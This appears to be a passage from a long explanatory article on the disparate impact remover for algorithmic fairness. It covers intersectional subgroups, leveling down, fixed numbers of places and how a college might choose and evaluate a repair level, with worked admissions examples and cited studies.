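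Feldman and colleagues repaired the Adult census data in this way. To measure fairness, they calculated disparate impact ratios for white women, non-white men and non-white women, each relative to white men, and averaged the three. This average can seem acceptable even when one group's ratio is low. For example, ratios of 1.0 for white women, 0.95 for non-white men and 0.6 for non-white women average 0.85.

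In the MathWorks example, averaging hides large differences between groups. Before the repair, the selection rates of four groups, each divided by the rate for White people, ranged from 0.42 for American Indian and Eskimo people to 1.72 for Asian and Pacific Islander people. These ratios averaged 0.85 before the repair and 0.86 after it. Judged by the averages alone, the original classifier would appear to satisfy the four-fifths rule and the repair would appear to have changed almost nothing. Dividing the lowest selection rate by the highest shows both the disparity and the improvement, since the result rose from 0.24 before the repair to 0.67 after it.

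Overall accuracy can also be misleading. When Chen and colleagues applied methods to both protected attributes at once, accuracy fell about as much as it did with one attribute. But the effect on precision (the share of people predicted to have the favorable outcome who do have it) was about five times as large as with one attribute, and the effect on recall (the share of people with the favorable outcome whom the classifier identifies) was about eight times as large. On average, the methods worsened both intersectional fairness and predictive performance in 18.6% of cases.

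Results also vary between subgroups and between datasets. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) reports that seven methods generally lowered selection rates for the most privileged of four intersecting groups and raised them for the two least privileged. Rates for the second most privileged group rose about as often as they fell. In *FairSelect*, Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian (2026) tested how 12 other methods, alone and in combination, affected intersecting subgroups. On artificial medical data, the methods generally reduced the disparities they were designed for. On real data about stroke risk, effects varied widely, and some combinations were counterproductive. Neither study shows how the disparate impact remover would perform, but both give a college reason to test a repair on its own data before relying on it.

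#### The cost of small subgroups

Each additional attribute multiplies the number of groups. Splitting applicants by five races, two sexes and whether a parent has a degree makes 20 groups. If a college has 2,000 applicants and one race makes up 2% of them, that race has 40 applicants, or about 10 in each of its four subgroups. Since the smallest group sets the number of steps, the repair would have at most 10 steps for everyone.

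The twelve-applicant example shows the extreme case. Dividing the applicants by both race and sex produces eight groups, four of which have only one woman each. With groups this small, the repair has only one step and gives all twelve applicants the same score of 57.5. Nobody passes, so the pass rate is zero in every subgroup.

*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, a 2026 paper, rejects treating every intersection as a new protected group because the number of groups grows exponentially and too few people remain in each. Feldman and colleagues were more optimistic because the Adult data are large enough for four sizable groups. But they based this on overall accuracy, which depends mainly on the biggest groups. *MIFair* (2026) describes a different method, applied during training. On the Adult data, its probability estimates were less reliable for underrepresented subgroups,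 particularly non-white ones, which limited how much bias it could remove.

Small subgroups also make the results hard to check. Suppose a classifier gives every applicant a 50% chance of selection, whatever their subgroup. It will still select four or fewer people from a subgroup of 10 about 38% of the time. When it does, the subgroup's selection rate is at most 0.8 times the 50% rate elsewhere, so the subgroup appears to suffer disparate impact. With eight such subgroups, there is a 98% chance that this happens to at least one. The chance of a false alarm for a single subgroup falls to 5% when it has about 80 people.

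So a college shouldn't assume that the merged rate for several small groups describes each of them, but it also shouldn't treat every low rate in a group of 10 as proof of bias. It can report the number of people behind each rate and combine several years of applicants to get a steadier estimate. Where a college can obtain more records, Langbridge and colleagues' approach of collecting them until a subgroup's distribution stabilizes would help with the repair itself.

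### Choosing which subgroups to protect

Even unlimited data would not allow a college to achieve parity for every possible subgroup. *Correspondences between Privacy and Nondiscrimination* (2018) proves that some subpopulation will always show disparate impact under any selection system of interest. If a college admits some men and rejects some women, one such subpopulation is the applicants who are male or were rejected. However fair the college's decisions were, the women's admission rate in this subpopulation is zero, because it includes only the women who were rejected, while the men's rate is the same as before.

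That subpopulation is artificial because the admission decisions define it. But an ordinary characteristic may happen to pick out part of it, and the result will look like discrimination against women with that characteristic. The paper notes that chance becomes a more likely explanation as the characteristic becomes more contrived, such as being from Spain and over 40. A large gap for Black women deserves more concern than an equally large gap for a subgroup found by trying thousands of combinations.

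The choice of subgroups also affects how well mitigation works. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025), the performance of two other methods on unbiased test data depended heavily on which subgroups they used, on all four datasets. A college should therefore choose its subgroups before it sees the results, starting with the races it would otherwise pool and the combinations of race and sex that have enough members.

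The college can then search for subgroups it didn't anticipate. *humancompatible.detect* (2025) describes a free Python toolkit that looks for the subgroup with the greatest bias, including in data where each protected attribute looks fair on its own. For one of its measures, the number of records needed grows only in proportion to the number of protected attributes, even though the number of subgroups grows exponentially. A search through many subgroups will tend to find some gaps due to chance, so the college should confirm any gap it finds on records it didn't use in the search.

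## Finding out who gains and who loses

Whether a repair raises or lowers a group's scores depends on which other groups are in the data. Suppose a college has three applicants from each of three groups. The Asian applicants scored 60, 80 and 90, the White applicants 55, 65 and 75, and the Hispanic applicants 50, 60 and 70. At each rank, the median of the three groups' scores is the White score. A full repair therefore leaves the White scores unchanged, raises every Hispanic score by 5 points and lowers every Asian score.

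If Black applicants with scores of 40, 45 and 55 replace the Asian applicants, the Hispanic scores are in the middle. White applicants now lose 5 points each, although their original scores have not changed.

| Group | Original scores | Repaired with Asian, White and Hispanic applicants | Repaired with White, Hispanic and Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 60, 80, 90 | 55, 65, 75 | not in the data |
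| White | 55, 65, 75 | 55, 65, 75 | 50, 60, 70 |
| Hispanic | 50, 60, 70 | 55, 65, 75 | 50, 60, 70 |
| Black | 40, 45, 55 | not in the data | 50, 60, 70 |

With a pass mark of 65, two White applicants pass on their original scores, two pass under the first repair, and one passes under the second. For Hispanic applicants, the numbers are one, two and one. So a college that starts to record multiracial applicants separately, or leaves out a group because it is too small, may change the results of people in every other group.

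An applicant's position can also change while her score stays the same. The White applicant who scored 75 originally ranked third of nine, behind two Asian applicants. After the first repair, she shares first place with one Asian and one Hispanic applicant.

### Leveling down

With two groups, some software may use the lower score at each rank as the target. In the earlier ten-person example, this would lower group A's scores to match group B's and leave group B's unchanged. At the pass mark of 64, the number of people passing would fall from three to one in group A and stay at one in group B. Nobody would be better off, but the disparate impact ratio would rise from 0.33 to 1.

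The outcome is different if the college lowers the pass mark to 60. Four people then pass, the same number as originally, with two from each group.

Philosophers use "leveling down" to mean reaching equality by making some people worse off and no one better off. The leveling-down objection is that a theory that values only equality would have to count this as an improvement. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) give the example of Jackson, Mississippi, which closed all its public swimming pools after a court ordered it to desegregate them. The Supreme Court let the closure stand in 1971. This made access equal for Black and white residents by leaving both groups without public pools.

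They argue that fair machine learning often levels down without anyone deciding that it should. In their example, a system that predicts lung cancer misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Its developers can reduce the difference by classifying more Black patients as high risk. When doing more of this would reduce accuracy unacceptably, they can still close the remaining gap by classifying fewer white patients as high risk. The system then misses more cancers among white patients, and no Black patient benefits.

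Developers rarely set out to change predictions in both groups. They usually look for the most accurate model with a small enough gap between the groups, and changing the least certain predictions reduces accuracy the least. Changing some uncertain predictions in both groups therefore loses less accuracy than making all the changes in one group, which would soon require reversing confident predictions.

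Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code for exponentiated gradient reduction from Fairlearn and reweighting from AIF360. Both methods raised the disadvantaged group's selection rate and lowered the other group's. They acknowledge that this alone doesn't prove leveling down, because the other group's loss may have been necessary for the disadvantaged group's gain. They did not test the disparate impact remover.

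#### A test of the remover

In *Reranking individuals*, Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024) tested AIF360's version of the remover. They trained a neural network on the Adult census data to predict incomes above $50,000, with gender as the protected attribute. The remover succeeded by the usual measures, since the gap between men's and women's selection rates fell from 26.0 to 16.4 percentage points and accuracy rose from 80.6% to 82.5%.

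But the share of all people selected also fell, from 24.7% to 17.4%. Women make up about a third of the Adult data, so these figures imply that men's selection rate fell from about 33% to 23% and women's from about 7.4% to 6.5%. The gap narrowed by almost 10 points, but women were also slightly less likely to be selected than before. Among people who actually earned over $50,000, the gap between men's and women's chances of selection grew from 13.9 to 18.1 points.

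The cutoff is part of the reason, because the classifier selected everyone with a predicted probability above 50%, however many people that was. Across all the methods in the study, the share selected from the Adult data ranged from 0.5% to 39.3%. Goethals, Favier and Calders therefore object to comparing methods at their default cutoffs. A user of the remover could lower the cutoff until the classifier again selected 24.7% of people, then check how many of the additional people selected were women.

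#### Replies to the objection

Strict egalitarians, who think equality is good in itself, can accept that leveling down improves things in at least one way. Most egalitarians also value people's welfare, so they can say that closing the pools made Jackson more equal but worse overall. For them, the objection is a reason not to judge a repair only by the gap that remains.

Another reply is that some advantages were never justified. If a college required applicants to have attended a school that admitted only boys, dropping the requirement would make men worse off compared with women, but they would lose only an unfair advantage. The same could be true of test scores if part of group A's lead comes from expensive coaching that adds nothing to preparation for college. Lowering group A's scores to remove that part would make them a more accurate measure of preparation.

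Leveling down can also be a form of protest. Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licenses to anyone until the state decided whether same-sex couples could marry. Many gay and lesbian residents supported this because it was temporary and pressured the state to extend the right to marry. Mittelstadt and colleagues think such justifications seldom apply to machine learning, where developers rarely say what larger goal a lower rate for one group would serve.

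The legal principle of anti-subordination leads to a similar view of leveling down. Under this principle, the test is whether a policy keeps a group in an inferior position. Keswani and Celis (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness From the Perspective of Legal Anti-discrimination Principles*, contrast it with anti-classification, which requires that decisions not depend on race or gender. A repair that hides race but leaves Black applicants with no more places than before might satisfy anti-classification but would do little to advance anti-subordination.

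Mittelstadt and colleagues instead propose "leveling up," which sets a minimum rate that every group must reach. Lowering one group's rate does not help another group reach that minimum. On the Adult data, they raised women's selection rate to match men's and left men's unchanged. Leveling up typically reduces accuracy more than ordinary methods do for the same degree of equality, and it also means selecting more people.

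### When the number of places is fixed

A college with a fixed number of places can't level up this way. Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *Resource-constrained Fairness*, point out that once all the places are full, selecting more people from one group means selecting fewer from another. If the college in the three-group example has three places, it gives two to Asian applicants and one to a White applicant before the repair. After the repair, each group gets one, so a Hispanic applicant takes an Asian applicant's place. If the data has Black applicants instead of Asian ones, a Black applicant takes a White applicant's place.

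The leveling-down objection doesn't apply to such an exchange, because somebody gains. Goethals, Delaney and colleagues prove that with a fixed number of places, doing as much as possible for the worst-off group leads to equality. As long as another group is better off, the college can help the worst-off group by giving it one of the better-off group's places. In their view, leveling down would mean leaving places empty to make the rates match.

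When places move from one group to another, percentages can make the gain and the loss look unequal. Suppose 900 of 1,000 applicants are White and 100 are Black, and a classifier selects 84% of the White applicants and 60% of the Black applicants. Equalizing the rates without changing the total number selected would make both 81.6%. The rate for Black applicants would rise by 21.6 points and the rate for White applicants would fall by 2.4, but each change represents about 22 people.

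The number of available places often matters more than the choice of fairness settings. *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) reports an experiment that tested 9,000 combinations of fairness goals and capacity limits. Capacity determined the cutoff in 80.8% of them. When there was room for 25% of people, a method that ignored the limit selected about four times too many. The experiment tested the choice of cutoffs, not the repair of features, but someone assessing a repair has the same reason to compare results at the number of places available.

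Predicting well for every group also matters more when the number of places is fixed. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026) warns that allocation can be very unbalanced if a model has better information about one population than another. It also proves that some fairness requirements can cause an unlimited loss of benefit, compared with giving the places to the people expected to benefit most, while the loss under the two requirements it proposes is limited.

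### Equal scores, unequal chances

People with the same repaired score may not have the same chance of success. In the ten-person example, the second-best person in group A scored 80 and the second-best in group B scored 60, and the repair gives both 70. Suppose the raw scores are accurate, so someone with 80 has an 80% chance of success and someone with 60 has a 60% chance. A classifier trained on equal numbers of people like these two will predict a 70% chance for a repaired score of 70, which is 10 percentage points too low for the person in group A and 10 too high for the person in group B.

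Who suffers from these errors depends on what the prediction is for and where the cutoff lies.

| Decision | Before repair | After repair | Who may be hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan for a predicted chance of at least 65% | A gets a loan, B does not | Both get a loan | B, who has a 40% chance of default and not the predicted 30% |
| Loan for a predicted chance of at least 75% | A gets a loan, B does not | Neither gets a loan | A, who had an 80% chance of repaying |
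| Tutoring for a predicted chance below 65% | B gets tutoring, A does not | Neither gets tutoring | B, who loses help |
| Tutoring for a predicted chance below 75% | B gets tutoring, A does not | Both get tutoring | B, if A takes the last place |

A loan can help or harm the borrower. Of 100 borrowers in B's position, 60 would repay and probably be glad of the loan, but 40 would default. Goethals, Delaney and colleagues note that default can end in bankruptcy. College admission carries a similar but milder risk, since some students leave with debt and no degree.

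Some evidence suggests that the benefits of admission outweigh that risk. After California ended race-based affirmative action at its public universities, underrepresented minority students earned fewer degrees and lower wages, according to a 2023 study by Bleemer that Keswani and Celis cite. The study examined a change in admissions policy, not repaired scores, but it suggests that turning these students away did not protect them.

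In tutoring, no such benefit offsets the error, so a college that uses repaired data for admissions should not reuse the same predictions to decide which students to support.

Repair can also make average predictions wrong for whole groups. If the repaired features hide race completely, a classifier's average prediction must be the same for every race. In the college data, 72% of White students and 56% of Black students earned degrees. If the two groups were equal in size and the average prediction was right overall, it would be 64% for both groups, 8 percentage points too low for White students and 8 too high for Black students.

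In one of the artificial datasets that Poe and El Mestari repaired, 80% of a group of 20,000 had the favorable outcome, compared with 20% of a group of 9,000. A classifier that used only fully repaired values and was right on average would predict a favorable rate of about 61% for both groups, which is 19 points too low for the larger group and 41 points too high for the smaller one. In another dataset, half of each group had the favorable outcome, so the average prediction could be right for both. The size of the error therefore depends on the gap in outcomes, not on the gap in the feature.

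This analysis assumes that the original scores mean the same thing in both groups. If the test understated group B's ability, the repaired score could be the correct one. To check, a college can repeat the earlier comparison of graduation rates, this time among past students with similar repaired scores instead of the same original score. If 80% of those in group A and 60% of those in group B graduated, the repaired score is misleading about both groups.

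The students in that comparison should resemble the people the college will judge. In *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?* (2020), Maity, Mukherjee and colleagues study a different intervention, which forces a model to have equal average error in a majority and a minority group. They prove that this can improve the model overall if the minority is a large enough share of the people it will judge, as can happen when the training data underrepresented that group. If the training data already matched the groups' shares among those people, the requirement tends to make the model worse. A college whose past students were mostly White could therefore misjudge the effect of a repair on a more diverse pool of applicants.

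### Gains and losses across eight methods

*Software Fairness Dilemma*, whose results for intersecting groups appear in the previous section, provides the broadest evidence on who gains and who loses. Its main experiment tested eight methods, with one protected attribute at a time, on data about income, reoffending, credit, bank deposits and healthcare needs. Combining the datasets and attributes with four types of classifier gave 32 tasks, and the researchers ran each method 20 times on each task. They counted a change in a group's rate only if it was statistically significant.

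Among the 256 combinations of method and task, the advantaged group's selection rate fell in 52.0% and rose in 7.4%. The disadvantaged group's rate rose in 64.1% and fell in 3.1%. The table shows average rates over the 32 tasks for six of the methods. The last two columns show the share of people selected by the classifier among those who actually had the favorable outcome, such as a high income.

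| Method | Advantaged group selected | Disadvantaged group selected | Successful people selected, advantaged | Successful people selected, disadvantaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9% | 34.8% | 70.4% | 60.5% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 46.2% | 35.4% | 65.4% | 64.9% |
| Reweighting | 44.6% | 38.5% | 64.6% | 66.1% |
| Equalized odds processing | 46.5% | 39.2% | 66.0% | 63.1% |
| FairSMOTE | 46.2% | 39.7% | 66.9% | 68.7% |
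| MAAT | 46.4% | 37.9% | 66.0% | 64.0% |
| LTDD | 45.6% | 37.9% | 65.9% | 64.9% |

The gains and losses don't cancel out, although the researchers describe this pattern as zero-sum. With adversarial debiasing, which trains a model so that its predictions do not reveal the protected attribute, the advantaged group lost almost 3 points and the disadvantaged group gained less than 1. With FairSMOTE, which adds artificial training records, the advantaged group lost about as much, but the disadvantaged group gained almost 5.

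The eight methods did not include the disparate impact remover. The most similar one was LTDD, which finds and removes the biased parts of features. With LTDD, the advantaged group's selection rate fell in 15 of the 32 tasks and rose in 2, while the disadvantaged group's rate rose in 17 and fell in 2. Some effects were much larger than average. In one task, the advantaged group's rate fell from 82.8% to 61.6%. The largest gain for a disadvantaged group was from 60.6% to 78.8%.

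Earlier studies of image and language models had found more leveling down. In some, fairness methods made results worse for every group, and in others they hurt the best-off group without helping the worst-off. This may be because large image models fit their training data almost perfectly, so a method can appear to work in training and then fail on new cases. The models in *Software Fairness Dilemma* still made errors on 9% of their training data, and the groups' gains and losses were much the same on new data as in training. But the remover's result on the Adult data suggests that leveling down can also happen with ordinary tables, at least when the cutoff stays at 50%.

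#### Changing only one group's predictions

The researchers also tried to avoid the losses by using predictions from MirrorFair, the most effective of the eight methods, only for the disadvantaged group and keeping the original predictions for the advantaged group. Compared with using MirrorFair for everyone, this gave the advantaged group a higher selection rate in 19 of 32 tasks and a lower one in 1. The disadvantaged group's rate was about the same in 31 tasks. As one would expect, the gap between the groups was larger in 16 tasks and smaller in 1. Accuracy was about the same in 28 tasks.

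A college could do something similar with quantile repair by using group A's scores as the target. In the ten-person example, two more people in group B would then pass, and no one in group A would lose a pass.

Both approaches need extra places. Using MirrorFair for one group raised the overall selection rate by 3.3 percentage points, while using it for everyone raised the rate by 2.3. The researchers call the 1-point difference marginal. But a college would be switching from its original classifier, so using MirrorFair for one group would require 33 more places for every 1,000 applicants. If the college doesn't have them, it must raise the cutoff, and some people in group A will lose their places after all.

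### Why different people gain and lose

Two methods can each equalize acceptance rates between groups by changing decisions about different people. In a small example from *When mitigating bias is unfair* (Krco, Laugel and colleagues, 2023), one model does this by rejecting a man whom the original model accepted, and another by accepting a woman whom the original rejected. The two models are equally fair and accurate by the usual measures, but the first accepts a third of the applicants and the second accepts two thirds.

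They then adjusted the methods to have similar accuracy and fairness, and compared them on five datasets. They listed the people whose predictions each method changed. Of all the people on at least one list, fewer than 9% were on every list. This figure somewhat exaggerates the disagreement, because a single unusual method can shrink the overlap among all of them. But the methods also differed in how many people they selected. On the Adult data, a method that changes the features selected about 17% of men and women, and a method that changes uncertain predictions selected about 9%.

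The same method can affect different people each time someone trains the model, so whether a particular person gains or loses can be largely a matter of chance. Over ten runs on the Adult data, adversarial debiasing changed 11.6% of predictions on average, but only 4.2% of people had their prediction changed in every run. For exponentiated gradient reduction, the figures were 18.9% and 0.06%.

Krco and colleagues did not test the disparate impact remover. Quantile repair can give the same values every time, but a classifier trained on the repaired values may still vary from run to run.

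Goethals, Favier and Calders measured how much the remover changes people's ranking. For each of five datasets, they ranked people by the original classifier's scores and by the scores of a classifier trained on repaired data. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of people in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. Tau is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Overall, it ranged from 0.77 on the Adult data to 0.99 on Dutch census data.

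The order also changed within groups, although the repair is supposed to preserve it there. On the Adult data, tau was 0.73 among women and 0.76 among men, which means that about 14% of pairs of women and 12% of pairs of men switched order, if there were no ties. On the Dutch data, fewer than 1% of pairs did.

Quantile repair keeps everyone's order on each feature, but it changes the distances between people, so their order can change when a classifier combines features. Suppose one woman scored 80 in mathematics and 60 on the verbal test, and another scored 65 and 70. The first has the higher total, 140 to 135. If the repair changes their mathematics scores to 72 and 64 and leaves the verbal scores alone, their order on each test stays the same, but the second woman now has the higher total, 134 to 132. Retraining a neural network can also change the order, because training starts from random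 settings.

Goethals, Favier and Calders argue that this reordering makes sense only if the original scores were biased within groups, for example if they understated the ability of older women more than that of younger women. If the bias affects all women in a way that leaves their order correct, a different cutoff for each group can equalize the rates without reordering anyone. A college that repairs its features may have to explain to a Black applicant why she lost her place to another Black applicant who used to rank below her, and the usual argument for narrowing the gap between races doesn't justify that.

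### The figures an assessor should ask for

A gap or ratio can't show any of these effects, so an assessor should ask for each group's rates before and after the repair, with the number of people used to calculate each rate. The table is an invented example of what a college could provide. The college tests both classifiers on 1,000 past students whose outcomes it knows, and each selects 600 of them.

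| Group | Students | Selected, before and after | Newly selected | Newly rejected | Graduates rejected, before and after | Predicted and actual graduation rate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 600 | 68%, 62% | 18 | 54 | 15%, 20% | 68%, 70% |
| Asian | 100 | 74%, 66% | 2 | 10 | 12%, 16% | 69%, 75% |
| Hispanic | 200 | 41%, 54% | 36 | 10 | 50%, 40% | 65%, 60% |
| Black | 100 | 36%, 54% | 24 | 6 | 49%, 36% | 64%, 55% |

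White and Asian students lose a net 44 places to Hispanic and Black students. The repair changes the decision for 160 students in all, including 16 Hispanic and Black students who lose a place they had before. Some of these reversals may be unavoidable, but the college should look at who these students are before it says the repair helped their group.

The graduation columns show that the number of graduates among the 600 selected students falls from 511 to 506, a loss that isn't visible in the selection rates. The classifier rejects fewer Hispanic and Black graduates and more White and Asian ones. It also overestimates Black students' graduation rate by 9 percentage points, which would matter most if the college used the same predictions to assign tutors.

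The college should train each classifier several times and report the range of results. If the repaired classifier selects between 45 and 60 Black students depending on the run, a single figure of 54 is a poor guide to what next year's applicants can expect. The college should also repeat the table for any other number of places it might offer. A repair that moves 44 places when the college selects 600 students could move far fewer when it selects 100, or move them between different groups.

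## Choosing the amount of repair and comparing other methods

A college can use the same figures to decide how far to repair its data. A higher repair level usually brings the groups' selection rates closer together and makes the classifier less accurate. The size of both effects depends on the data, so the college has to measure them.

### Choosing a repair level

The college first sets aside some past students, ideally the most recent class, and doesn't use them until it has chosen a repair level. It splits the rest at random into training students and validation students. At each repair level from 0 to 1, it works out the repair from the training students, applies it to both sets, trains the classifier and records how well the classifier performs on the validation students. It repeats this with perhaps 30 different random splits.

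The table continues the invented example from the previous section, in which the college selects 600 of 1,000 students. The figures are averages over the splits, and the last column shows the range that covers 90% of the splits. The college would also record each group's two error rates.

| Repair level | White selected | Asian selected | Hispanic selected | Black selected | Graduates among the 600 | Lowest rate ÷ highest rate | Range of that ratio |
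|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 74% | 41% | 36% | 511 | 0.49 | 0.37 to 0.60 |
| 0.4 | 66% | 71% | 46% | 41% | 511 | 0.58 | 0.45 to 0.71 |
| 0.6 | 64% | 70% | 50% | 46% | 510 | 0.66 | 0.52 to 0.79 |
| 0.8 | 63% | 68% | 52% | 50% | 509 | 0.74 | 0.59 to 0.88 |
| 1 | 62% | 66% | 54% | 54% | 506 | 0.82 | 0.66 to 0.98 |

The college should write down its rule for choosing a repair level before it sees these figures, because afterwards it could write a rule to justify almost any row of the table. It might take the lowest level at which the ratio averages at least 0.7 and the number of graduates falls by no more than 3. Under that rule, it would choose a repair level of 0.8. If it had required an average ratio of at least 0.8, no level would qualify, because only full repair reaches that ratio, and it reduces the number of graduates by 5. The college would then have to try another method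 or openly change its requirement.

### Why one split can mislead

The ranges in the table overlap a lot, so one split could easily give a ratio of 0.75 at level 0.6 and another could give 0.70 at level 1. Only 100 of the students are Black and only 100 are Asian, so a few decisions can change the ratio noticeably.

The more settings a college tries, the more likely it is that the best one did best by chance. FairPrep, the benchmarking system that Oldfield and colleagues built, tries 99 cutoffs for each classifier. Doing that at 11 repair levels would produce 1,089 combinations. If the college has a fixed number of places, that number determines the cutoff, which avoids much of this problem.

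Some of the variation comes from training. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) trained each model on a small subset of the data and tested it on the full population, which rules out luck in the choice of test cases. For many datasets and types of model, the gap in selection rates still varied much more than accuracy did. So if a college compares one repaired classifier with one unrepaired classifier, it may credit the repair with a difference that retraining alone would have produced. It should also train several classifiers at level 0, and one of them may have a smaller gap without being less accurate.

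Repeating the splits doesn't add any students. If the college's past classes were unusual, all 30 splits will be unusual in the same way, so the college needs a final test on the students it set aside.

Choosing a repair level from a confidence interval is more cautious than relying on a single estimate. Del Barrio and colleagues calculated an interval for the disparate impact ratio at each repair level, with gender as the protected attribute. For logistic regression with their random repair, the interval first reached 0.8 at a level of 0.3, with an error rate of 20.7%. At the same repair level, random repair produced a higher ratio than geometric repair for logistic regression, but the two methods gave much more similar results for random forests. A level that works for one repair method and classifier therefore can't be carried over to another.

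### When the labels are biased

Accuracy is the share of predictions that match the recorded labels, so it is only as reliable as those labels. Suppose 100 employees from each of two groups are candidates for promotion, and 60 in each group deserve it. In the past, managers promoted all 60 deserving candidates in group A but only 40 of the 60 in group B. A classifier that selects exactly the deserving candidates will disagree with the record about 20 of the 200 people, for an accuracy of 90%. A classifier that copies the managers will score 100%. If a repair replaced the second classifier with the first, measured accuracy would fall by 10 points, even though the repair had corrected 20 mistakes.

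The firefighters' exam is an extreme case. The data had no labels, so Feldman and colleagues counted everyone with an original combined score of at least 70% as someone who should pass. This made the unrepaired scores perfectly accurate by definition, and every change the repair made to the list of passes counted as an error. They acknowledge that the exam may not measure a firefighter's ability perfectly, and write that lower accuracy may be the desired result if the original accuracy came from past discrimination.

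A degree is a less subjective label than a promotion, but it still partly depends on how the college treated its students. The college can repeat the test using a different outcome as the label, such as whether students returned for a second year. If the rule then gives a very different repair level, the choice depends heavily on the label, and the college should explain why it prefers one label to the other.

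### The original experiments

Feldman and colleagues measured how repair affected balanced accuracy, which is the average of a classifier's accuracy on people with the favorable label and its accuracy on people with the unfavorable label. With a linear support vector machine, fully repairing the Adult census data for gender lowered balanced accuracy from about 74% to 72%. Fully repairing the German credit data for age lowered it from about 72% to 50%, which is no better than chance.

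A classifier can select groups at equal rates without being able to tell good applicants from bad ones. In the German credit data, 700 of the 1,000 people have good credit. A classifier that approved everyone would have a disparate impact ratio of 1 and an accuracy of 70%, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as random guessing. A college that recorded only plain accuracy could miss this failure.

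All three of their datasets had ratios below 0.8 before repair, and repair could raise each ratio above that threshold. Some partial repairs produced ratios above 1, meaning the classifier selected a larger share of the minority than of the majority. Feldman and colleagues consider this unfair to the majority. Ratios can exceed 1 because the relationships between columns remain after repair and can favor either group. The college's rule should therefore set an upper limit on the ratio as well as a lower one, or divide the lowest rate by the highest, as in the table above.

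They also reported that, at any given level of fairness, some repaired version of the data gave better accuracy than the earlier methods they compared it with. The comparison favored the remover, which could draw on many repair levels and three classifiers, while the results for the other methods came from an earlier paper. Even without repair, their logistic regression was fairer and more accurate than that paper's. They suggested this was because theirs gave the two classes equal weight.

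#### Why the cost differed so much

Feldman and colleagues suspected that the difference between the Adult and German results came from the labels themselves. Two invented cases show how the labels could matter.

In the first example, group A's scores are spread evenly from 600 to 800 and group B's from 500 to 700, and the top half of each group graduates. Any single cutoff between 600 and 700 classifies 75% of students correctly. After a full repair, one cutoff separates graduates from non-graduates in both groups, so accuracy rises to 100%.

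In the second, the groups are equal in size, and everyone in group A scores higher than everyone in group B. The graduation rate is 80% in group A and 20% in group B, but within each group the score is unrelated to graduating. Predicting that only the high scorers will graduate gives a balanced accuracy of 80%. A full repair reduces this to 50%, because the score was useful only as a sign of group membership.

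The second case would explain the German result only if being over or under 25 predicted repayment almost as well as all the original features together, which seems unlikely. The repair may instead have damaged useful information. The dataset is small, the smaller age group limited the number of steps, and Feldman and colleagues had already dropped the unordered categories. In many of the remaining columns, large numbers of applicants could have had the same value.

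Hiding the group doesn't have to reduce accuracy this much. Lazri, Dervovic and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Fairness and Accuracy in Data-Restricted Binary Classification*, calculated how much accuracy the best possible procedure would lose on three datasets: the Adult data, law school records and the Dutch census. They divided each dataset into 256 types of person and found the most accurate classifier that met a chosen set of fairness requirements. They then reassigned people to types in the way that hid the protected attribute while keeping that classifier as accurate as possible. This typically lowered accuracy by a further 2 percentage points or so at most, though the loss reached 6.1 points for one combination of requirements on the Dutch data.

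A college probably won't match these results with the remover. The procedure that Lazri and colleagues used processes all features together and uses the labels to determine how the features change. The remover does neither. Their figures also leave out the accuracy already lost in making the classifier fair.

In several tests on the Adult data, the remover reduced accuracy little or not at all. A full repair for race lowered accuracy by 0.6 points in MathWorks's test, and Goethals, Favier and Calders saw accuracy rise. But the Adult dataset is large, and a small college's records may behave more like the German data.

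### Newer comparisons

The remover never changes the labels, so a disparate impact ratio calculated from them stays the same after repair. Oldfield and colleagues calculated the ratio this way and report that it stayed at 0.360 on the Adult data, 0.788 on COMPAS (a collection of records on criminal defendants) and 0.897 on the German credit data. They conclude that a repair that preserves ranks is not enough to correct entrenched disparities, but their figures can't support this. The user who reported a fault in AIF360 also calculated the ratio from the labels, and Defrance and colleagues' info sheet on AIF360's remover wrongly describes it as changing them.

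Reweighing scored a perfect 1.000 on all three datasets only because it sets its weights to make this ratio equal 1. FairPrep can also train classifiers and measure their predictions, which would test the remover properly, but the published results of that kind cover only reweighing, with logistic regression on the Adult data.

The remover left consistency unchanged to three decimal places on every dataset, which is puzzling. Consistency measures how often people with similar features have the same label, so a repair that changes the features should alter it at least slightly. Either the repair changed very little or the program compared people by their original features.

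#### Predicting depression

In *Fairness and bias correction in machine learning for depression prediction*, Dang, Cascarano and colleagues (2024) tested how the remover affects classifiers' predictions. They used four health datasets of between 911 and 461,033 people each, with protected attributes that included sex, ethnicity, age and income. They compared the remover with reweighing, deleting the protected attribute, and two methods that adjust a trained model's output. One of these two, their own method, lowers the cutoff for disadvantaged groups until the model finds as large a share of the depressed people in those groups as it does in the whole population.

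The remover, reweighing and the adjusted cutoffs all generally made the models substantially fairer without making them less accurate. But the remover scored best in only 1 of 32 scenarios, compared with 12 for reweighing and 18 for the adjusted cutoffs.

The scoring partly explains this. Dang and colleagues measured fairness by equal opportunity rather than statistical parity, the remover's target, and they gave accuracy more weight than fairness. Under their formula, a model with 70% balanced accuracy and a gap of 10 points scores 0.733, higher than the 0.724 for a model with 68% and a gap of 2 points. A count of first places also doesn't show how close the remover came in the other 31 scenarios.

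#### Private synthetic data

The least favorable recent result comes from Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*. They trained classifiers on artificial records that imitate a real dataset, with enough random noise added to protect the privacy of the people in it. They used four datasets and three types of classifier, and repeated each experiment 20 times. The protected attribute was gender in the two income datasets and race in COMPAS.

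The remover gave almost the same results as using no fairness method, and in some cases it made both fairness and accuracy slightly worse. Reweighing reduced the gap in selection rates more reliably. Angelozzi and Arcolezi think the remover failed because they prepared the data the same way for every method, and that preparation did not meet the remover's requirements. The noise in the artificial records could also have blurred the differences the repair is meant to remove, so the result may not hold for a college's real records.

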